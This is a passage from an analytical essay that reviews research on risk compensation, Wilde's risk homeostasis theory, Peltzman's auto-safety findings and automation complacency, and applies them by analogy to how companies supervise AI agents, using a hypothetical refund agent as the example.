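As early as 1949, the road researcher Reuben Smeed accepted that drivers would go faster on better roads but saw no reason why the result should always be exactly the same number of accidents. Evans tests that point by comparing actual and expected safety changes in 24 cases. He writes:

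*actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change*

Here *f* measures how people respond. It is the offset share with the sign reversed, so full offsetting means *f* = −1. Evans finds examples above and below −1, including some close to zero.

| Change | What happened | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams hidden inside car doors | No measurable change in driving | About zero |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger safety margin | Between zero and 100% |
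| Faster acceleration when crossing in front of a car | Drivers used 0.37 of the extra 0.50 seconds | 74% of the extra margin |
| New traffic signals | Different types of crashes, same total | About 100% |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people per pedestrian crossing | Above 100% |

Some of these classifications are rough. For example, cities install traffic signals mainly to reduce delay, and pedestrians may choose painted crossings on busier roads. But the theory is right only if full offsetting is the normal result, and in most of Evans's cases the offset was smaller or larger. For seat-belt laws, Evans estimates that it was close to zero.

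The hidden door beams are a particular problem for Wilde's theory. Ordinary risk compensation predicts no response to a safeguard that drivers don't notice. Under homeostasis, drivers should eventually respond even to these beams, because fewer people die and the roads come to seem safer. Evans knows of no safety change invisible to road users that produced a measurable response, and he thinks drivers learn too little from news reports and acquaintances' injuries for these to have much effect. In Wilde's loop, the accident rate may have too weak an effect on people's sense of danger.

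Evans also points to large, lasting differences in risk. American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Even if average speeds had doubled over that period, the risk per hour would still have fallen by a factor of five. In Evans's more recent data, some rural roads had more than nine times as many deaths per mile as urban motorways. Drivers cannot easily even out such differences, just as a pilot cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

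In a 1998 rebuttal, Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively. Wilde had cited an article suggesting that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, but omitted the many studies that found fewer driver deaths in such cars. Critics make a similar complaint about his view of childproof medicine bottles, which he thought had failed because parents stored them less carefully. One early US study credited child-resistant packaging with saving more than 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs. In Canada, poisoning deaths among young people fell by 47% in the 35 years after 1962. The Canadian figure is weaker evidence, because deaths from other kinds of injury fell by similar proportions.

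The theory also has an internal problem, because costs and benefits can explain why people accept some risk without implying that they will always accept the same amount. Wilde defines the target as the level of risk that brings the greatest net benefit, and a safeguard can change which level that is. A driver with better brakes can save some time and still be safer than before, and Evans notes that models of rational drivers usually predict this kind of partial offset. In the retailer's budget example, the fraud filter lowered the preferred number of harms from 10 to 6. Trammell's model produces a constant risk only when *k* is zero.

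### Wilde's replies

Wilde responds to the figures on deaths per mile by looking instead at deaths per person, the rate that the theory predicts will return to the target. Safer roads may let people travel further for each death without reducing deaths per person. Wilde says the rate of road deaths per person in North America was about the same in 1996 as in 1923.

The distinction is important, but finding the same rate in two years does not show that it stayed near a target between them. American road deaths per person fell by more than half between the mid-1960s and 2012. In *Two methods of transport-safety myth building*, Adams (2011) objects to crediting seat belts, airbags and drink-driving laws with the long decline, because deaths per mile had been falling since the Model T. Adams estimates that British deaths per distance travelled have fallen by about 5% a year since 1950, which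 compounds to roughly 95% over 60 years. This is a good reason not to treat the trend as proof that a particular law worked, but it does not support a theory that requires a stable rate per person.

A defender can still say that the target level of risk fell, perhaps because people became richer, older or less tolerant of danger. But nobody observes the target directly. If deaths stay level after a new law, the defender can say that the target held, and if deaths fall, the defender can say that the law or something else changed it. Evans complains that the theory became a "moving nebulous target" as its supporters adapted it to each refutation. He allows that today's drivers might feel as safe as drivers did in 1920, but says this is very different from claiming that accident rates stay constant.

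The charge of unfalsifiability does not apply to every version of the theory. The Munich researchers classified ABS in advance as a measure that would not change the target level of risk, so they made a prediction that could fail. Supporters also argue that many studies are too narrow, because making one place safer may move accidents to another. That claim is testable too if they say beforehand where the extra accidents should appear and how long the adjustment should take.

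### What a target would look like among deployers

Suppose the retailer has a target of 10 harmful refunds a month. The fraud filter halves the total to 5. Managers then give the agent more claims, until it handles 2,000 a month instead of 1,000 and makes 10 harmful refunds again. If a second safeguard halves the rate again, they raise the number of claims to 4,000, and the total returns to 10. In the budget example, by contrast, nothing pushed the total from 6 back to 10.

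A single return to 10 harms would be weak evidence of a target level, because harms at a growing business might pass 10 on their way to 20. A target would look more plausible if harms settled near the same level after several safeguards of different strengths, and if managers cut the agent's work whenever harms rose above that level. Researchers would need records of permissions and review as well as incidents, because the month after an unusually bad one will probably be better even if nobody changes anything.

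They would also have to count incidents across all tiers. If strict approvals make the refund agent safer, managers might respond by giving the research agent access to customer records. The refund agent's incidents would then stay low while the company's total returned to its old level. A study of the refund agent alone would miss this.

Most deployers would struggle to judge their level of risk from serious incidents because they see so few. Suppose a retailer's agent leaks customer records twice a year on average, and a new safeguard halves that rate. If leaks occur independently, the retailer would have at most one leak in about 41% of years without the safeguard, and two or more in about 26% of years with it. Managers could wait years before they knew whether the safeguard had worked. In the meantime, they would probably respond to what they can see, such as the safeguard's presence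 or a month without leaks, which is ordinary risk compensation.

Poor detection also makes recorded incidents an unreliable measure of harm. If the retailer finds a fifth of its harmful refunds and better logging raises that to two fifths, recorded incidents double although actual harm has not changed. Managers aiming for a fixed number of recorded incidents would then restrict the agent, and might give it more freedom if the logging later failed.

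A target is more believable for frequent losses that the company already counts. If managers allow the refund agent to lose $1,000 a month and extend its work whenever losses are lower, they will behave much as Wilde predicts. The target is then a written allowance that executives can reduce. They could also follow Wilde's advice by paying a bonus for staying below it, though staff would then have a reason to leave some losses unreported.

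## The case that offsetting is small: evidence from roads and racing

Wilde's theory predicts an offset share of 100%. The economist Sam Peltzman reported almost exactly that share for American car-safety rules seven years before Wilde published the theory. Later researchers have mostly found that people offset only part of a safeguard's benefit, usually less than half. They studied drivers, cyclists and other individuals, so their results apply to deployers of AI agents only by analogy.

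### Peltzman's estimate

In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, summarised those studies and tested whether the rules had lowered the death rate.

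*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman estimated the number of people who would have died without the rules. Using American data from 1947 to 1972, he worked out how the death rate before regulation had varied with alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed, the cost of accidents, income and a time trend. He then projected that relationship into the regulated years. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

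The year-by-year data suggested that deaths among car occupants had fallen while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had risen, as one would expect if better-protected drivers drove more aggressively. But Peltzman acknowledges in his abstract, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, that his comparison across states did not show the same pattern.

Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time. In a LibreTexts model of this, intensity equals *S* × *r*, where *S* is the quality of the safety features and *r* is the risk of an accident. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − *r*) × intensity, or *S* × *r* × (1 − *r*), which is highest at *r* = 50% whatever *S* is. If *S* doubled and driving didn't change, the risk would fall to 25%, but the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%. The full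 offset results from the formula chosen for satisfaction, and other formulas give partial offsets or none. Peltzman's theory doesn't determine the size of the offset, so his case for a complete one depends on his data.

Even if his result is correct, it measures more than risk compensation. The abstract gives two reasons engineers had overestimated the benefit: drivers responded to the devices, and some people would have demanded safer cars without regulation. Similarly, if the retailer was going to buy its fraud filter anyway, a law requiring it would prevent no additional harm, even though nobody had taken an offsetting risk.

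Peltzman was interested in whether the rules had reduced deaths and serious injuries, as intended, and did not measure whether drivers were better off. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, recalls arguing, at the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time.

### What the critics changed

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules, so a modest error in the projection can change the answer completely. The table is based on 100 actual deaths and the engineers' estimate that deaths would be 20% higher without the devices.

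| Projected deaths without the rules | Expected deaths with the rules and unchanged driving | Actual deaths | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 100 | 100% |
| 110 | 92 | 100 | 45% |
| 120 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Critics first attacked the projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains H. C. Joksch's criticisms and Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the time-series equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, included others that were correlated with each other, and omitted important factors. The comparison across states and the time series gave different results for several influences on deaths, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident records.

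Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, drew on data that Peltzman had not considered. Several researchers had found that belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants in crashes. Peltzman could accept this finding and still hold that drivers crash more often. Robertson's more damaging claim was that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of how drivers behave.

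Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, re-estimated the effect with data up to 1981. They added the shares of driving on rural roads and limited-access highways, the share of miles driven by trucks, and the average weight of cars. If cars became lighter over the same period, leaving out weight would make the rules appear to cause deaths that were due to smaller cars. They found some sign of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

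*Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, calls Peltzman's results erroneous. Peltzman's critics showed that his data could not support a claim of complete offsetting, but some of them still found that drivers offset part of the benefit.

### Seat-belt laws and people outside the car

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because they took effect on known dates and states adopted them at different times. Vrolix describes a study by Graham and the economist William Evans of all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

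These increases apply to smaller groups than the 8% fall does, although they look larger. According to LibreTexts, the United States had 36,650 road deaths in 2018, including 7,354 people who were not in or on a motor vehicle and almost 5,000 motorcyclists. With that mix, an 8% fall among car occupants would prevent about 1,900 deaths a year, and the increases in the other groups would add about 800, for an offset share of around 40%. This estimate is rough because the mix of deaths was different in the 1980s and the increases come from only some states.

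British results followed a similar pattern. After a seat belt law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. The statisticians Harvey and Durbin, who made these estimates, did not rule out risk compensation but thought other factors might explain the increases.

Garbacz's results changed when he studied New Zealand, where he found that belt use had about half as large an effect on total deaths as on occupant deaths. He took this as support for offsetting, but some of the gap may be arithmetic. If car occupants account for 60% of road deaths, a 10% fall in their deaths lowers total deaths by 6%, even if nobody drives differently.

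Death counts also cannot show whether belted drivers took more risks. Researchers observed driving directly when the Canadian province of Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law and belt use rose from 16% to 77%. They recorded speeds, following distances, stopping at amber lights and left turns across traffic, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers became slower on expressways. On these measures the offset was zero or slightly negative, though drivers could have become less attentive in ways roadside observers would miss.

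### Airbags and anti-lock brakes, driver by driver

National and state totals also do not show who bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy airbags first, a simple comparison will make airbags look more protective than they are. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) therefore followed individual drivers in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. Their sample covered 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, with 6,234 yearly records. During that time, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes (ABS).

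Winston and colleagues jointly estimated drivers' choice of safety equipment and their chance of an accident. To separate the two, they used insurance discounts and earlier ownership of the same equipment, which they assumed would affect what people bought but not how often they crashed. The assumption is debatable, because someone who chose an airbag in a previous car may also be a more careful driver. If it holds, the accident equation measures a device's net effect, which is the protection it gives combined with any change in driving.

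They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices, and that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips. But they had no data on speed, and their estimates are very imprecise. Of the 646 accidents in the original sample, only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 69% to a rise of about 29%.

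The offset share also depends on what engineers had expected. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues compare their 20% with a government prediction of up to 40%, which gives an offset of about half. But earlier in the paper they cite government estimates of 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths, and the offset is zero if the 20% estimate is used. They concede in the footnote that they cannot reject partial or even complete offsetting, but the sample also has too few injuries to reject zero offsetting.

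The evidence that drivers respond is better for ABS, because researchers have measured driving as well as crashes. In a study that Vrolix reviews, Oslo taxi drivers with ABS stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, while those without it stayed 2.8 seconds behind. The US road-safety agency NHTSA found that cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but that an increase in single-vehicle crashes offset these gains. Some of the increase may not be due to risk-taking, because a driver who can still steer while braking hard may swerve off the road.

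Maheshri and Winston, who helped write the airbag study, later criticized the field as a whole in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, arguing that researchers have to choose between identifying what causes accidents and asking limited questions about policy. Research on deployers will probably face a similar constraint, since a controlled test of one approval screen would not show what a company does with all its agents.

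### Stock-car racing

Racing data avoid many of the problems with road data. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory, the drivers are all highly skilled and races usually stop for rain. As noted earlier, racing drivers also have an unusually strong motive to offset a safety gain.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident records to test how recklessness changed as cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the data cover 1972 to 1993, and making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars improved, which a change in who was racing cannot explain.

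There is strong evidence that drivers offset safety improvements, but only by a small amount. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, a car that is 10% safer and driven 2% more recklessly produces 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 times as many injuries. Injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset share of 18%. A later study by Andrew Maness, which Sex Drugs Economics (2014) summarises, covered 662 races between 1994 and 2013 and found that a 10% safety improvement increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. The same calculation gives an offset share of up to 34%.

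*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) studies a rule requiring drivers to wear a restraint that protects the head and neck in a crash. It uses race-level data and treats the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. The restraint doesn't protect spectators or pit crews, so the rule only increased the danger to them. However, other safety changes were made in the same period, and comparing races before and after the rule may not fully separate its effect from theirs.

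*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* suggests that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That would be an offset share of about 100%, so estimates vary a good deal even within motor racing.

### Helmets, masks and medicine

Studies in other fields also find small or inconsistent effects. Fifteen studies of male circumcision, which lowers a man's chance of catching HIV, found that circumcised men who have sex with men were no more likely to skip condoms or have multiple partners. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this compensation was partial at best.

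The evidence on bicycle helmets is more mixed. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues review several studies in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023). One found that helmets had no effect on cycling speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, concluded that helmets had reduced injuries and found limited evidence of any harmful effect.

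In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave each laboratory participant an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and described the headgear only as a mount. People with the helmet scored higher on measures of risk-taking, although the tasks involved nothing a helmet could protect them from. If the result holds generally, a safeguard could encourage risks that it does nothing to reduce. For example, a "monitored" badge on the retailer's refund agent might lead staff to take more risks with other agents too. But this was one experiment with laboratory measures, which is too little evidence to support a theory of how deployers behave.

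### Hedlund's four conditions

Four conditions that Hedlund set out in 2000 help explain these differences. People compensate for a measure only if they notice it, it affects them (by changing how a task feels or how safe they think they are), they have a motive to take more risk, and they are free to change their behaviour.

Drivers did not respond to the hidden door beams in Leonard Evans's list because they did not notice them. This explanation also fits a go-kart experiment described by Vrolix, in which people who drove first without a belt sped up after putting one on, having felt the difference. Some researchers therefore expect drivers to respond more to brakes, which they feel at every stop, than to airbags, which they don't feel until a crash. The Formula One estimates point the other way, with drivers responding more strongly when a crash became less deadly. This may be because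 racing drivers know their equipment well enough to respond to it without feeling it work.

The Israeli data in Vertlib and colleagues' own study illustrate the role of motive in offsetting. They matched speeding tickets from 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars and found that models with driver-assistance alarms, such as lane warnings, received roughly 11 to 14% more tickets. After they accounted for how prone each model's drivers were to other violations, measured by parking tickets, the association appeared only among violation-prone drivers. An average across all drivers would have hidden this difference. But the study compared car models, so it cannot prove that the alarms caused anyone to speed.

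Nobody seems to have tested Hedlund's conditions on deployers of AI agents. Applying them to three controls on the retailer's refund agent is therefore an inference, but it suggests that the retailer would respond quite differently to each control.

| Condition | Hidden monitor that blocks suspicious refunds | Approval prompt for each refund over $100 | Hard limit that stops the agent paying over $100 |
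|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it? | Clerk no; managers may see losses fall | Yes, constantly | Yes, when a claim exceeds the limit |
| Affected by it? | Only through lower losses | Clerk loses time; managers feel safer | Larger claims need another route |
| Motive for more risk? | Managers want more output | Clerk wants speed; managers want more output | Strong if many claims exceed $100 |
| Free to change? | Managers can extend the agent's work | Clerk can check less; managers can extend the agent's work | Not on payment size, unless staff can lift the limit |
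| Likely offset | Small at first, larger once managers trust the lower losses | Potentially large | Small for large payments, but risk may move elsewhere |

Keeping the monitor secret would prevent offsetting for less time than keeping a car's door beam secret. Drivers rarely learn that a beam has saved someone, but a retailer counts its fraud losses every month. A manager who sees those losses halve may extend the agent to new products without knowing why they fell. To keep the monitor from encouraging this, the retailer would also have to hide the monitor's results, and managers then couldn't judge whether it was worth its cost.

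The approval prompt is the control most exposed to offsetting, because it meets all four conditions for both the clerk and the managers. Managers can also cite it as visible assurance that a human is checking when they ask to let the agent handle larger refunds. The human check provides less assurance if the clerk starts approving faster at the same time.

A permission limit removes the fourth condition, but only for the action it covers. By Hedlund's rule, that should be enough to prevent risk compensation there, even if everyone notices the limit and resents it. Managers could still have the agent handle many more $90 refunds, or cut the review of small ones. A clerk could also split a $180 refund into two payments, though that would be avoidance rather than risk compensation.

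### From drivers to deployers

Offsets measured among drivers might overstate offsetting by deployers whose agents mostly endanger other people. Drivers who take a bend too fast risk their own lives, but when a retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money and the retailer loses a little goodwill. As the earlier budget example showed, a company that bears few of the losses gains little from a safeguard against them, so it has less reason to expand in response.

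But such deployers may be taking too much risk before any safeguard is in place. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making car insurance compulsory. They found that insurance increased traffic deaths, because drivers who did not bear the full cost of an accident took less care. A deployer with little liability is in a similar position to an insured driver, so a low offset share at such a company would not show that its agents are safe.

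The harm from offsetting can also fall on people the safeguard never protected, like the pit crews in NASCAR. A filter that protects the retailer from fraud may lead managers to process more claims with less review, and honest customers would then be wrongly refused more often. The retailer's loss figures would include the drop in fraud but not the harm to those customers.

In a company, several people also divide up what a driver does alone. The manager who can extend the agent's work may never see a safeguard operate, which could weaken any offsetting or delay it until a monthly report arrives.

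The largest difference between driving and deploying agents is probably scale. Road researchers mostly measure how people drive, and a driver with better brakes still has one car and limited hours to drive it. A retailer can put ten times as many claims through its agent within a day. The studies of roads and racing are therefore a better guide to whether deployers will relax their supervision of each task than to how many more tasks they will hand over.

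## Loss of attention when automation seems reliable

A company can also come to supervise its agents less closely without anyone deciding to. Psychologists have studied this problem, called automation complacency, in pilots, plant operators and drivers. On this view, the main danger of automation that usually works is that nobody is watching when it fails, and this can happen even in a careful organisation that does not want to take more risk.

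Risk compensation and complacency should look different in a company's records. A manager who takes more risk because of a new safeguard changes a setting, such as the refund limit or the share of claims that staff review, and can explain why. The change should come soon after the manager learns of the safeguard, and should be smaller where mistakes cost the company more. With complacency, the settings stay the same, but the clerk who reviews claims misses more errors as weeks pass without incident, especially when other work is pressing. The clerk would still report checking every claim. Penalties can change the manager's decision, but restoring the clerk's attention requires redesigning the job.

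In practice, complacency is hard to distinguish from what an economist would call a sensible use of scarce attention. A clerk with a dependable agent has good reason to answer a ringing phone instead of checking the agent's work. The clerk is complacent when they check less than they would think right if they knew how often the agent was wrong.

### The flight simulation

The first experimental evidence came from a computer game resembling a cockpit. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs at once. The participants did two by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. The third was to watch four meters for readings that drifted out of range. A computer corrected most of these faults, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

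Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the computer caught 14 faults in every block for half of the participants and 9 in every block for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers warned everyone that the computer would miss some faults, but also told them to concentrate on the manual jobs.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. In all 11 later blocks, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but never caught up.

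*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had other work besides watching the meters, they again caught fewer failures after about 20 minutes if the computer's reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the meters was their only job, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. This suggests that a retailer might gain more by taking the clerk off the phones than by asking the clerk to be more vigilant.

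In the 1992 results, how well people supervised a computer depended on whether its performance changed. People supervising the computer that always caught 14 faults did no worse than people supervising the one that always caught 9, so the results don't show that better automation makes people less attentive. Both computers were far less reliable than a useful agent. Even the better one failed twice every ten minutes, while a clerk might wait days for the refund agent's next serious mistake.

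Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks to handle, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. An experienced clerk can therefore probably become complacent too.

A modest loss of attention can cancel a large improvement if the supervisor was checking well to begin with. Suppose the refund agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims and the clerk catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. A better model halves the errors to 5, and only 1 would get through if the clerk still caught 80%. If the catch rate falls to 60%, 2 get through again, and the offset share is 100%. Whenever an improvement halves the errors, the offset share equals the fall in the catch rate divided by the original miss rate,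 here 20 ÷ 20. If the clerk had caught only 20% of errors to begin with and then stopped checking altogether, the offset share would be 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

### Out of practice

Even an attentive clerk could miss a bad refund after forgetting how to recognise one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about operators of industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Automation leaves people to handle the abnormal cases, which demand the most skill, but takes away the routine work that kept them skilled. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for months may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to do this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

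Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training. But a deployer would be tempted to cut the training budget for staff who almost never intervene. Some of the early supervisors may also be relying on skills they learned before the work was automated. The retailer's current clerk processed refunds by hand for years before the agent arrived, but the next one may never have done so.

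Bainbridge is sceptical of simple ways to keep people alert. Citing experiments on vigilance, she argues that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The single-task result from 1993 is more encouraging, but those sessions lasted only 30 minutes and contained frequent failures.

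She also warns against deliberately making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Planting incorrect refunds in the clerk's queue might have the same effect. The retailer could probably avoid this by telling clerks that it plants some errors and revealing each one after the clerk has decided. Clerks would then get practice without coming to think that the agent had got worse.

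Her harder objection is that companies often install a computer because it decides better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The clerk can judge whether a refund looks acceptable, but if the agent weighs 50 signals of fraud, nobody can repeat its reasoning in the few seconds available, however attentive or practiced they are.

### Drivers who only have to watch

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This job is more like the clerk's than ordinary driving is. Researchers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent 29 drivers Volvos with such a system, called Pilot Assist, for four weeks and filmed them. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports how much of their time on motorways and similar roads the drivers spent on distractions such as phones,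 food and grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with the system than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Group C also drove more miles, had a later version of the software, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference.

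The pattern fits complacency, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about one hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Group A's increase is statistically compatible with no change. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a threefold rise in disengagement, but it concerns an earlier analysis of group A, so it adds no independent evidence.

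Some of this behavior was probably deliberate rather than a loss of attention. A driver who has come to trust the system may decide that it is now safe to eat lunch, which is risk compensation. A study of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot makes deliberate adjustment seem more likely. The car reminded drivers to touch the wheel when it sensed no movement, and escalated the warnings if they didn't respond. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time and go back to what they were doing, and around the reminders they spent more time looking away or with both hands off the wheel.

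The measure of compliance improved as attention got worse, which is worrying for a deployer. A retailer that judged its clerk by how promptly they gave approvals could miss a similar loss of attention.

Speed is easier to classify, because the driver sets it. In *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, 40 drivers used cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. They were speeding in 77% of manual driving, 95% of driving with adaptive cruise control, and 96% when the car also steered. When speeding with the technology, they went about 7 mph over the limit instead of 6. Insurance Journal (2021) gives the researchers' estimate that the faster speeds raise the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. That estimate considers only speed, and other research has found that drivers using the same technology leave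 more space in front. Still, the same car can evidently lead a driver to choose a higher speed on the first day and to watch the road less by the third week.

It is unclear whether partial automation reduces crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared crash rates per mile for Nissan and BMW vehicles in 17 US states, looking at the crashes that partial automation should be best at preventing. BMWs with the system did no better than BMWs that only corrected drivers who drifted out of their lane. Nissans with it crashed less on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have used it, so the difference may be due to who bought the system. In an early bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2019) credited Nissan's system with preventing crashes, but its later analysis of insurance claims found no added benefit.

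This does not show that inattention cancelled a safety gain, because partial automation may have added little safety to begin with. Many of the same cars had automatic emergency braking, which already cuts rear-end crashes by up to half. Cicchino also knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on when they crashed. Nobody can calculate what share of the gain was offset without a good estimate of how many crashes the system would have prevented with attentive drivers.

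Emergency braking intervenes briefly and otherwise leaves the driver in control, whereas partial automation takes over the driving and leaves the driver to monitor it. If that difference explains part of the results, staff who process refund claims themselves, with a filter that blocks suspicious refunds, should stay more attentive than staff who only approve an agent's work. The crash data cannot confirm this explanation because the two technologies also prevent different crashes.

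### Overseers and engineers working with AI

A person who has no real decision to make might feel less responsible for the result and look less carefully. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these effects with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble and had seven seconds to choose a response. An AI system greyed out any of the six possible actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

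People with a single option felt less responsible than those with more. They also made better decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong answers. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference to either result. Participants could always reject every option, but did so in under 2% of decisions, perhaps because that would not have saved the drone.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt and did not test whether they watched less carefully. The drone was simulated and the overseers were amateurs. The finding about a single option is nevertheless relevant to approval screens. The retailer's clerk can formally approve or reject a refund, but may feel that approving is the only option if rejecting means an hour of paperwork and an angry customer.

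In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied people more like those who deploy agents. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. The engineers could build a page for updating user profiles, start a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

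None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it (one passage in the paper implies that two did). Only two caught flaws that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code accepted any user number sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. Years of experience did not predict who caught the flaws.

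Bappy and colleagues argue that coding agents move security work from writing code to reviewing it. If so, agents replace a task that people do well while actively engaged with the kind of supervision that proved fragile in the flight simulation. One engineer admitted to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and no longer reading line by line. But nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study cannot show that the agent caused the omissions. Engineers often neglect security anyway, and one participant said the same result would not be good enough at work. In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which the paper cites, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

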